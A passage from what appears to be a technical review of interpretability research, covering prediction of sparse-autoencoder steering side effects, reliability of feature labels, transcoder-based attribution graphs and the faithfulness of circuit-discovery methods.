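The broadest attempt is Evan Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan took existing SAEs for four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and sampled 300 features from each, leaving out those that almost never or almost always fire. To steer with a feature, Duan added its decoder vector d to the residual stream at the last token of a 48-token passage:

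h′ = h + d

The passages included some that activate the feature strongly, some random ones, and some on which it barely fires or doesn't fire at all.

One outcome is whether steering has the same effect everywhere. A model's logits are its raw scores for every possible next token. If Δᵢ is the change in the logits on passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change over n passages, then

stability = (1/n) Σ |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

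A feature that promotes the same words on every passage scores close to 1. Duan also used a signed version, without the absolute value, which gives a lower score to a feature that sometimes pushes in the opposite direction.

The other outcome is collateral change. Duan watched a fixed set of features in an SAE at a later layer and counted how many of their activations moved by more than 0.05. A stronger push will usually move more of them, so one version divides by the size of the effect:

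collateral per unit of effect = (average number of later features that move) / (average length of Δᵢ)

The four groups of predictors are the geometry of the encoder and decoder vectors, including crowding; activation statistics, such as firing frequency; co-activation statistics, which describe which other features fire at the same time; and the direct effect on the output. The direct effect is the decoder vector multiplied by the model's output matrix, which gives the change in the logits if no later layer altered the signal.

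### How much the statistics add to firing frequency

Duan combined the predictors with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, which helps when many predictors overlap. Using five-fold cross-validation, Duan fitted the regression on four fifths of the features, predicted outcomes for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every feature had a prediction. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outcomes.

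The table shows results for the regression that used every predictor except activation strength. The gains are averages over eight outcome measures, several of which are variants of stability.

| Model | Average gain over frequency | Average gain over activation strength | Correlation with signed stability | Correlation with number of later features moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.390 | +0.249 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
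| Pythia-70M | +0.421 | +0.299 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.193 | +0.182 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.451 | +0.386 | 0.447 | 0.631 |

Frequency was an easy baseline to beat, because its correlation with the two outcomes in the table never exceeded 0.14 in any model. Activation strength was usually a better predictor, so the gains over it are more informative.

Llama's average gain isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it covers a partly different set of eight outcomes. One is the size of the effect, which is easy to predict in Llama. On the five outcomes all four models share, the gains over frequency average about 0.36 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Pythia, 0.15 for Gemma and 0.48 for Llama, so the models rank in the same order.

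Effect size could also explain some of the predictions. Of the four SAEs, only Llama's has decoder vectors that vary in length, and Duan added them without rescaling, so longer vectors changed the activations more. Decoder length had a correlation of 0.727 with effect size, so part of the high score for later features moved must come from longer vectors having larger effects. The regression still reached 0.474 in Llama for collateral per unit of effect, compared with 0.161 for frequency.

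For stability, Duan removed the part that effect size and natural activation strength could explain, then predicted the rest. The correlation for signed stability was 0.556 in GPT-2, 0.490 in Pythia and 0.366 in Llama. In Gemma it was 0.237, and for unsigned stability it was close to zero.

### Why the best predictor keeps changing

No single statistic did well everywhere.

| Model | Strongest single predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
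|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | Later features moved | 0.466 |
| Pythia-70M | Size of the direct effect on the output | Later features moved | 0.391 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder vector | Signed stability | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size of the direct effect on the output | Later features moved | 0.464 |

A linear approximation suggests why. For a small push, the change in a later feature j is roughly

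change in feature j ≈ gⱼ · d

where gⱼ is the direction in the residual stream to which feature j is most sensitive. Steering causes a lot of collateral change when d overlaps with many of these directions. Finding them would mean running the later layers, so the predictors are only stand-ins for them, and how good a stand-in is depends on the SAE and on how much of the model comes after it.

Crowding averaged 0.39 in GPT-2's SAE and 0.18 in Gemma's. In Pythia-70M, Duan steered after the fifth of six layers, so the direct effect of steering on the output is probably close to its total effect.

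Only the procedure transfers between SAEs, because Duan fitted a new regression for each one, which could use whichever statistics worked there. Somebody with a new SAE would have to steer with a few hundred of its features before they could rank the other tens of thousands without interventions.

Crowding can even be an advantage, depending on the goal. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. On Gemma-2-9B, features in crowded regions needed a weaker push, with a rank correlation of −0.546 over 73 features. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were weaker, between −0.16 and −0.27. On Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict how hard a push was needed among features that reached the target. Features that never reached it tended to be in more crowded regions, the reverse of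 the usual pattern.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering a feature also steers its neighbours. If two decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.4, pushing along one with a strength of 5 also pushes along the other with a strength of about 2. On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but their account fits Duan's finding that crowded features in GPT-2 cause more collateral change. Their account also means that successful steering is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because a feature labelled "refusal" might cause refusals mostly through its neighbours.

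### Choosing features that nobody has steered yet

Duan also tested whether the predictions help in choosing features, which a correlation across 300 features doesn't show. Duan trained the regression to predict a combined score that rises with stability and falls with collateral change per unit of effect, then used it to rank held-out features. Duan took 25 to 32 features from the top of the ranking (predicted clean) and as many from the bottom (predicted messy), limited both groups to similar predicted effect sizes, and steered with them on new passages. The regression used only geometry for GPT-2, and every predictor except activation strength for the other models.

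| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | p | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | < 0.001 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | < 0.001 | 0.682 vs 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | < 0.001 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both outcomes, but its result for collateral change isn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Llama showed the clearest reduction in collateral change, about a quarter, and effect sizes were nearly equal in the two groups. In Pythia, the clean features also had larger effects, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

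The random control group is the more useful comparison because someone without the ranking would choose features at random. In GPT-2, the clean features were significantly more stable than random ones, by 0.032, but their collateral change was not significantly lower (3.49 against 3.83). In Gemma, collateral change was almost the same in the clean group (0.433) and the random group (0.434). The ranking identified some bad features to avoid, but no especially good ones.

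The benefit is also fragile. When Duan switched Llama's SAE from 32,000 features to 128,000, the average gain over frequency was still 0.420, but similar screening no longer produced a significant difference on either outcome.

Stability was also very low in the larger models. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees, so even the best-ranked Llama features had a different effect on almost every passage. Scores were lower when more layers followed the steering point. They were about 0.8 to 0.9 with one layer left in Pythia, 0.5 to 0.6 with four left in GPT-2, and around 0.2 with 13 or more left in Gemma and Llama. The models differ in other ways too, but it would make sense if each additional layer let the context change the effect further.

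None of these outcomes involves the label. Suppose a feature is labeled "legal language", but steering with it promotes words about money on every passage and disturbs nothing else. The feature would be perfectly clean, but its label would be wrong about its effect. Duan's results are evidence that structural signals can predict something about interventions, which is more than most of the work on recurrence has shown, but they don't establish which explanations are true.

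### Accurate labels without a fixed effect

The opposite error is possible as well, because a feature can have an accurate label and an unstable effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study how a feature's effect varies. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active and removed it from each one:

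Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's own errors don't count as part of the effect. Each context gives one change. The first test is whether these changes all point in roughly the same direction, measured by the average cosine between pairs. If they don't, the next step is to look for looser patterns, such as changes in both directions along a single line, several clusters, or a space of a few dimensions.

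Hoang and colleagues applied this to three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They distinguished value-like features, which are tied to a fact such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which take part in an operation such as copying whatever word followed a phrase earlier in the prompt. The table shows the value-like features that were active in at least eight usable contexts.

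| SAE | Features analysed | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Most of the others were left unclassified, and nearly all the rest were classed as diffuse or high-dimensional. The exact counts depend on thresholds the team chose, and they cover one layer of one model. But they are consistent with the low stability Duan found at the same layer, using a different SAE and adding features instead of removing them.

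Pointer-like features were just as inconsistent. Of the team's 239 selections of such features across four tasks and three SAEs, only three had one consistent direction. Yet these features clearly mattered. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which words, removing nine of them from the TopK SAE cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active others left it at 93.6% on average.

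This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the model has to raise the logit of "apple" to copy "apple" and the logit of "car" to copy "car". The label "helps to copy the word that followed this phrase earlier" could be accurate even though the feature's effect on the logits changes with every prompt. A researcher who used predicted stability to filter labels would tend to discard accurate labels like this one.

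Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis needs an intervention for every context, so it measures an outcome and can't provide a signal in advance. That outcome would be a good target for Duan's method to predict. If weights and activation statistics could distinguish value-like from pointer-like features, a researcher would know which kind of label to write and which test to use.

### Detecting a word and producing it

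A more familiar mismatch is between what activates a feature and what it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They began with the logit lens, which normalises a feature's decoder vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the tokens the feature should promote, judging by its weights.

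The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on that list. It needs no intervention. To get the output score, Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the best-ranked token from the list:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

If the token has a probability of 0.8 and is near the top of the ranking, the score is about 0.8. The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is usually negligible for a neutral prompt.

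They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced fluent text about hair, but none of the tokens that activated it most were on its list of hair-related words, so a label based only on what activates it would probably leave out hair.

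Filtering by output score improved steering. The team counted how many words from a feature's 20-word list appeared in the generated text, and the average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random filtering didn't help. The gain is partly circular because the output score and the success measure use the same words. Part of it also comes from dropping early layers, but even among later layers the filter raised the average from about 0.8.

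AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test because it also measures whether the text is fluent and follows the instructions. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
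| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement. But the filter raised the score by a factor of only about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered rerun. The rest of the reported improvement comes from differences between the rerun and the original experiment, possibly in the sampled instructions or the model that judged the text.

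Computing the output score takes one steered run of the model per feature, so the score is closer to a quick test of the explanation "this feature promotes these words" than to a strictly structural signal. A feature's layer, however, is known in advance. If a feature comes from the first half of the model, a label saying that it makes the model produce a word is probably wrong, even if the feature reliably detects that word.

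### Features that miss their own concept

A label can also overstate what a feature detects, and the usual scores hardly test for this. Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests" and every passage that activates it is a harmful request. It might still fail to activate on half of all harmful requests. A detection test would rarely reveal these misses, because few of its random passages will be harmful requests.

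Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these misses. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 short passages that activate the feature and asked for 10 new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt contained no label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

A low score might mean that the new passages were bad imitations. To check, the team showed annotators 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

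The main results come from an SAE with a million features on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 2,061 features analysed, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. This is a kind of detection score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes as the share of the language model's guesses that are correct. Even among these 1,347 features, whose labels scored well, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer.

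The true rates could be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed nearly four fifths of the features in the widest SAEs.

The structural signals tested were almost useless for finding the insensitive features. Sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.06 with firing frequency and 0.06 with the similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its closest neighbour. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, though it is statistically detectable with so many features. The interpretability score correlated more strongly with sensitivity, at 0.24.

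The size of the whole dictionary was more informative. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in seven other types of SAE, including Matryoshka. One likely cause is feature absorption. An SAE with features for both "maths" and "algebra" can use fewer activations by leaving "maths" off whenever "algebra" is on, but then the label "maths" is no longer accurate. Wider dictionaries have more room for specific features like "algebra". At a given width, average sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more active features, which fits this account because these SAEs are under less pressure to limit activations.

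### Predicting the quality of a label

Fewer studies have tried to predict label scores directly, and their results are mostly correlations whose cause is uncertain. The best-known correlation is with kurtosis, which is high when a feature activates rarely but very strongly. *ICA Lens* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAE features with higher kurtosis got better automatic interpretability scores. Universal neurons also have high kurtosis. In three models, the paper found that high-kurtosis components tend to depend on little surrounding text and often respond to a single token or short phrase. The trigger is then visible in the examples, so it is easy to describe and check.

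*ICA Lens* presents this as a correlation, not a proven cause. If the correlation holds, kurtosis predicts how hard a feature is to label, which isn't the same as how often its label is true. A feature that depends on a whole paragraph could be just as real, but a labelling model given only a few words around each activation would miss what the feature responds to. The variety of tokens that activate a feature may also predict how hard it is to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that label scores fell as this variety rose, even in SAEs trained on models with randomised weights.

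*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that features that fire very often tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. Since activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent both ends of a single scale. Anyone who discarded every very frequent feature as untrustworthy would lose these scales.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that some mismatch between the directions of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is natural and necessary, because the encoder determines when the feature fires and the decoder supplies its content. The angle between the two vectors may therefore not show that a feature is faulty. The paper recommends using decoder similarity to find redundant features, since two features with different encoders can add nearly the same thing. It leaves open whether features with a large mismatch get worse labels.

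*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how well a general-purpose embedding of the text, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, could predict a feature's activity. The most and least predictable features had labels of similar quality, but the comparison used only 20 features from each end of the range and could have missed a moderate difference.

The most direct comparison with seed stability comes from biology. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Proteins have annotations, so the team could check features against known concepts without relying on a language model's labels. In each of 21 layers, they picked the best-matching feature for each concept. Among these 735 features, seed stability had a rank correlation of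 0.51 with match quality.

Most of that came from differences between types of concept. Within a single type, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.19. Stability still helped narrow a search. Among 4,881 features with low to middling firing frequency, those with a stability of at least 0.5 were about twice as likely to match a known concept. But stability predicted interpretability no better than residue precision, a simpler statistic that needs only one SAE. For this model, a researcher would have had little reason to train a second SAE just to decide which features to label first.

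## Connections between components and the shape of circuits

Statistics such as crowding describe a feature on its own or among its neighbours in the same dictionary. A feature is also connected to the earlier components that drive it and the later ones it drives. If a feature labelled "basketball" gets its strongest inputs from features for sports and famous players, those connections support the label with evidence that example passages don't provide.

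SAE features are awkward for this purpose because a nonlinear MLP sits between one layer's features and the next. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a small network like an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. Once transcoders replace the MLPs, features affect one another only by adding to the residual stream and reading from it, either directly or through attention heads.

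### Fixed weights between features

An active feature s adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A later feature t measures how far the stream points along its own encoder vector. The direct contribution of s to t is therefore

contribution = activation of s × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

The product in brackets is a virtual weight. It comes from the transcoders alone and is the same on every prompt. If s has an activation of 4 and the virtual weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t.

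Every such pair of features has a virtual weight, even if the two never fire together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem interference. It examined the connections of 1,000 features in an 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together.

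They tried to correct for this by bringing in how often the features fire together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(activation of s × activation of t) / average(activation of t)

After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But some pairs with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top, so the ranking depended heavily on the activation statistics. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches off another will rarely be active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

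### Labels read from the weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used virtual weights to write labels without any example passages or labelling model. Their method, WeightLens, works through a model from the early layers to the late ones. For each feature, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers, which are more than 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
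2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out, and borrows the tokens in those features' labels.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards the tokens that don't activate the feature.

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the second step matters. It fires on "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also receives a very strong connection from a layer-18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can take the right label from that feature.

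The third step is a small test of the label rather than a structural signal. It confirms that the feature fires on certain words, but not that it fires on nothing else. For a layer-3 feature, WeightLens confirmed the token "receptor". The resulting label is correct but badly incomplete, because the feature also fires on Python code for drawing plots. The weights do include a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but those words don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own, so WeightLens discarded them.

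Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens labels with two sets of labels based on activations, including those on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, using about 250 features per layer. WeightLens labels generally did better on clarity (whether texts written from the label activate the feature) and responsiveness (whether natural text that fits the label activates it more than random text). They did worse on purity (whether the feature fires only on text that fits). To test faithfulness, the researchers changed the feature's activation and checked whether the labelled concept became more or less common in the output. Every method scored low on this test, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of label describes a feature's effect more accurately. The researchers' explanation is that transcoder features are redundant, so changing a single one rarely changes the output much.

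WeightLens found a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It mostly fails on features that depend on context. In layer 12 of Gemma, for example, most features respond to very specific patterns, and few have any token that activates them by itself.

Neuronpedia's labels also scored worse on the features for which WeightLens found nothing. So, as with kurtosis, this signal probably shows which features are easy to label rather than which labels are true.

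The team's other method, CircuitLens, is meant for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention heads. One layer-12 feature fired on things with no clear theme. The tokens contributing through attention were words such as "the", "this" and "former", or earlier mentions of the same thing, so the feature seems to respond to references to something specific. CircuitLens produced far fewer labels of extremely low clarity than the activation-based methods did, but its faithfulness scores were also low.

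### Tracing influence on one prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and includes the influence that attention heads carry between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

They first run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. They then replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction and add back whatever the transcoder missed as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from this run. The altered model gives exactly the same output as the original, and the input to any feature is a plain sum:

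input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

The sum includes earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, and the weights now include paths through attention heads. Finally, the team prunes nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One ran from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other ran from Jordan's name and promoted basketball. Ablating the features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected from the graph.

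The error terms make the sum exact however poor the transcoder is, so an exact sum isn't evidence that the graph is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats such a graph as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

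Freezing attention also hides part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It didn't show how the model had picked 1945.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how little they rely on error terms. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

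B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error term. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or 0.67, because it also counts partly explained paths. Other circuit papers use "completeness" differently. Arora and colleagues use it to measure how much of the behaviour remains after ablating the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

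In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph built with separate transcoders at each layer had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for making these graphs, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Including more features can raise the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four types of transcoder, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the highest-scoring type. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from plain neurons, and these reach a perfect 1.0 if they include every neuron, but a graph that large would be unreadable.

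The scores also don't cover the simplified diagrams that readers usually see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether those diagrams are enough to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams omit routine steps. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits one earlier team interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Whether graphs predict interventions

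None of these papers reports whether graphs with higher scores better predict the effects of interventions, but two comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that they may not. Cross-layer transcoders had much better replacement scores than per-layer ones, but when the team perturbed features in both the original model and its replacement, replacements built from either type matched the direction of the original's response about equally well. Larger dictionaries also improved the graph scores, but the replacement models' responses were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

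Predictions about individual features are more accurate. On 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. A feature's total influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did. However, accuracy falls with distance from the perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the match got considerably worse over later layers.

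Part of the 0.72 may come from how the test works. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed" because the interventions freeze attention, as the graph does. The real test is whether the graph correctly predicts the indirect effects further along a path.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to FLUX.1, an image generator, and tested hypotheses from the graphs by changing features during generation and judging the final image. One test looked at cases where the generator gave an object its usual colour instead of the requested one. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features that fire together with the target. The people judging the images didn't know which intervention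 had produced them.

This evidence is useful because a signal based on connections ought to beat co-activation, a simple baseline. But the case studies came from searching about 150 graphs for hypotheses worth testing, so they don't show how often an arbitrary connection would hold up.

How well attribution scores agree with ablations also depends on the kind of ablation. *FlyHack* (2026) uses a model of a fly's visual system with 604 connections, few enough to ablate one at a time. When the ablation replaced a connection's signal with its average, attribution scores designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects, while scores designed for replacement with zero had a correlation of only 0.126. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the scores were designed for a different ablation from the one used to test them.

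### Graph shape and correct answers

The overall shape of a graph could also be a signal. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using documents supplied by a search step. They gave Llama 3 8B questions that require combining several passages, taken from three datasets, and had another language model mark the answers. For each dataset, they built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, merging features belonging to the same token.

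The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections per node and fewer groups of three nodes with no connection between them, and their influence was less concentrated on a single hub. Guo and colleagues interpret this as deeper and better-integrated use of the evidence.

They then trained a small network to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct. For each dataset, it trained on half of the graphs and was tested on the other 500, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, so guessing would score 50%. The only baseline was to ask Llama whether its answer was correct and take whichever of "Yes" or "No" it gave the higher probability. The network was more accurate than this baseline on all three datasets, by an average of 11.53%. This may be a relative figure, since the same paper describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. If so, a baseline accuracy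 of 60% would mean about 67% for the network.

The baseline was also weak. The classifier learned from hundreds of marked answers, while Llama had none, and a model that almost always says "Yes" to its own answers scores about 50% on a balanced test. Graph size could also explain some of the result, because longer texts produce more nodes, which affects density and the number of connections. Comparison with a classifier that used only text length and the probabilities of the answer's words would show how much the graph adds.

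Guo and colleagues' classifier predicts whether the answer is correct, which they call faithfulness. But whether an answer is correct doesn't determine whether the graph accurately describes how the model reached it. The study didn't check the graphs' connections by ablation, so it offers no evidence about which graphs to believe. Frozen attention is a particular concern here, because answering from documents depends on which passages the model attends to.

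The team intervened on attention by strengthening early attention within the question, weakening early attention to the documents, and strengthening the question's influence on the answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports the idea that some answers fail because the question has too little influence. But the team had derived the changes from the same set of questions and didn't compare them with other ways of reweighting attention.

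### Connected circuits

Researchers usually build the circuit for a task from attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and the simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects. The edges chosen this way need not connect to each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the selection also varies with how researchers define the graph and measure faithfulness.

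Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tried adding edges while keeping the circuit connected. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Elimadi plotted the share of the behaviour recovered against circuit size and measured the area under the curve. Keeping circuits connected raised the area by 0.81 for one version of edge attribution patching, EAP-IG, and by 0.48 for another, EAP-GP.

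The curve uses the logarithm of circuit size, so the largest possible area is about 10.4, and a gain of 0.81 is equivalent to recovering an extra 8% of the behaviour on average. The gain is large only relative to EAP-IG's starting score, which was 0.87 for one of the two models tested and 0.60 for the other.

Some of the benefit of connectedness could come from how researchers run circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which edges outside the circuit keep their values from a corrupted input, and edges inside it carry whatever the earlier components compute. Suppose the true path runs from the input to head A, then head B, then the output, and the first edge falls just below the cutoff for inclusion. Head A then receives only corrupted information, so the circuit recovers none of the model's behavior, even though both heads and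 the other two edges are correct. Restoring the missing edge could recover all of it. The disconnected circuit is a faulty explanation because it lacks a step, but its low score is not evidence against the parts it contains.

That may not be what happened here, because Elimadi describes giving the selected edges their values from the uncorrupted input, so a stranded edge would still carry its signal. The scores of the smallest circuits suggest another explanation. In the standard model, circuits of one to four edges recovered −97% of the behaviour, probably because the selection rule admits edges with large harmful effects. A connected circuit that small can hardly affect the behaviour, so it would score about 0. That change alone would add about 1.3 to the area, more than the reported gain. The improvement could therefore come entirely from circuits too small to explain the task.

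Researchers can also make a circuit connected just by adding edges. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces how a model refuses requests. Joining two separately discovered parts produced a connected circuit with 10,699 edges, while picking the top edges took 21,605 to produce a connected circuit that was comparably faithful. To test whether connectedness is evidence that a circuit is correct, researchers would have to compare circuits with random connected ones of the same size, or look for known circuits in artificial models.

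Even a real gain in measured faithfulness might not mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method, and shows that the worse circuit sometimes gets the higher faithfulness score. In one set of these misranked pairs, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

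Elimadi's main experiment examined a different signal, the simplicity of a model's representations, by comparing a standard GPT-2 with one trained to withstand small disturbances to its token embeddings. The second model had fewer SAE features active on the naming task (1,196 against 1,612), so one might expect it to have smaller circuits. The table shows how many edges each model needed.

| Share of behaviour recovered | Standard model | Model trained to withstand disturbances |
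|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The large differences in the last two rows come from fairly small differences in recovery. With 1,000 edges, the standard model's circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour and the other model's recovered 91%. The other model's recovery fell from 97% to 92% as its circuit grew from 2,000 edges to 4,000, so a few percentage points may be noise. But the advantage at 90% and 95% recurred in other models trained the same way and with a second body of training text, so it is probably real. Having fewer active features predicted a smaller circuit only at those high thresholds, though, and a smaller circuit isn't necessarily a more accurate explanation.

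## Rerunning circuit discovery on resampled data and changed settings

Researchers can repeat the search for a circuit with other prompts or settings and count how many edges reappear. Measuring this kind of recurrence takes the least compute because it doesn't require retraining the model or an SAE. Since the model stays the same, any differences between the circuits must come from the search or from the model handling different prompts differently.

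### How edge attribution patching works

Scoring an edge exactly requires ablating it, which means replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, and measuring how much the metric M changes. M could be, for example, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Doing this for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs.

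Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects for a prompt from two forward runs and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record every component's output.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
3. Compute gradients on the normal prompt. These give the rate at which M would change if the input to each component changed slightly.
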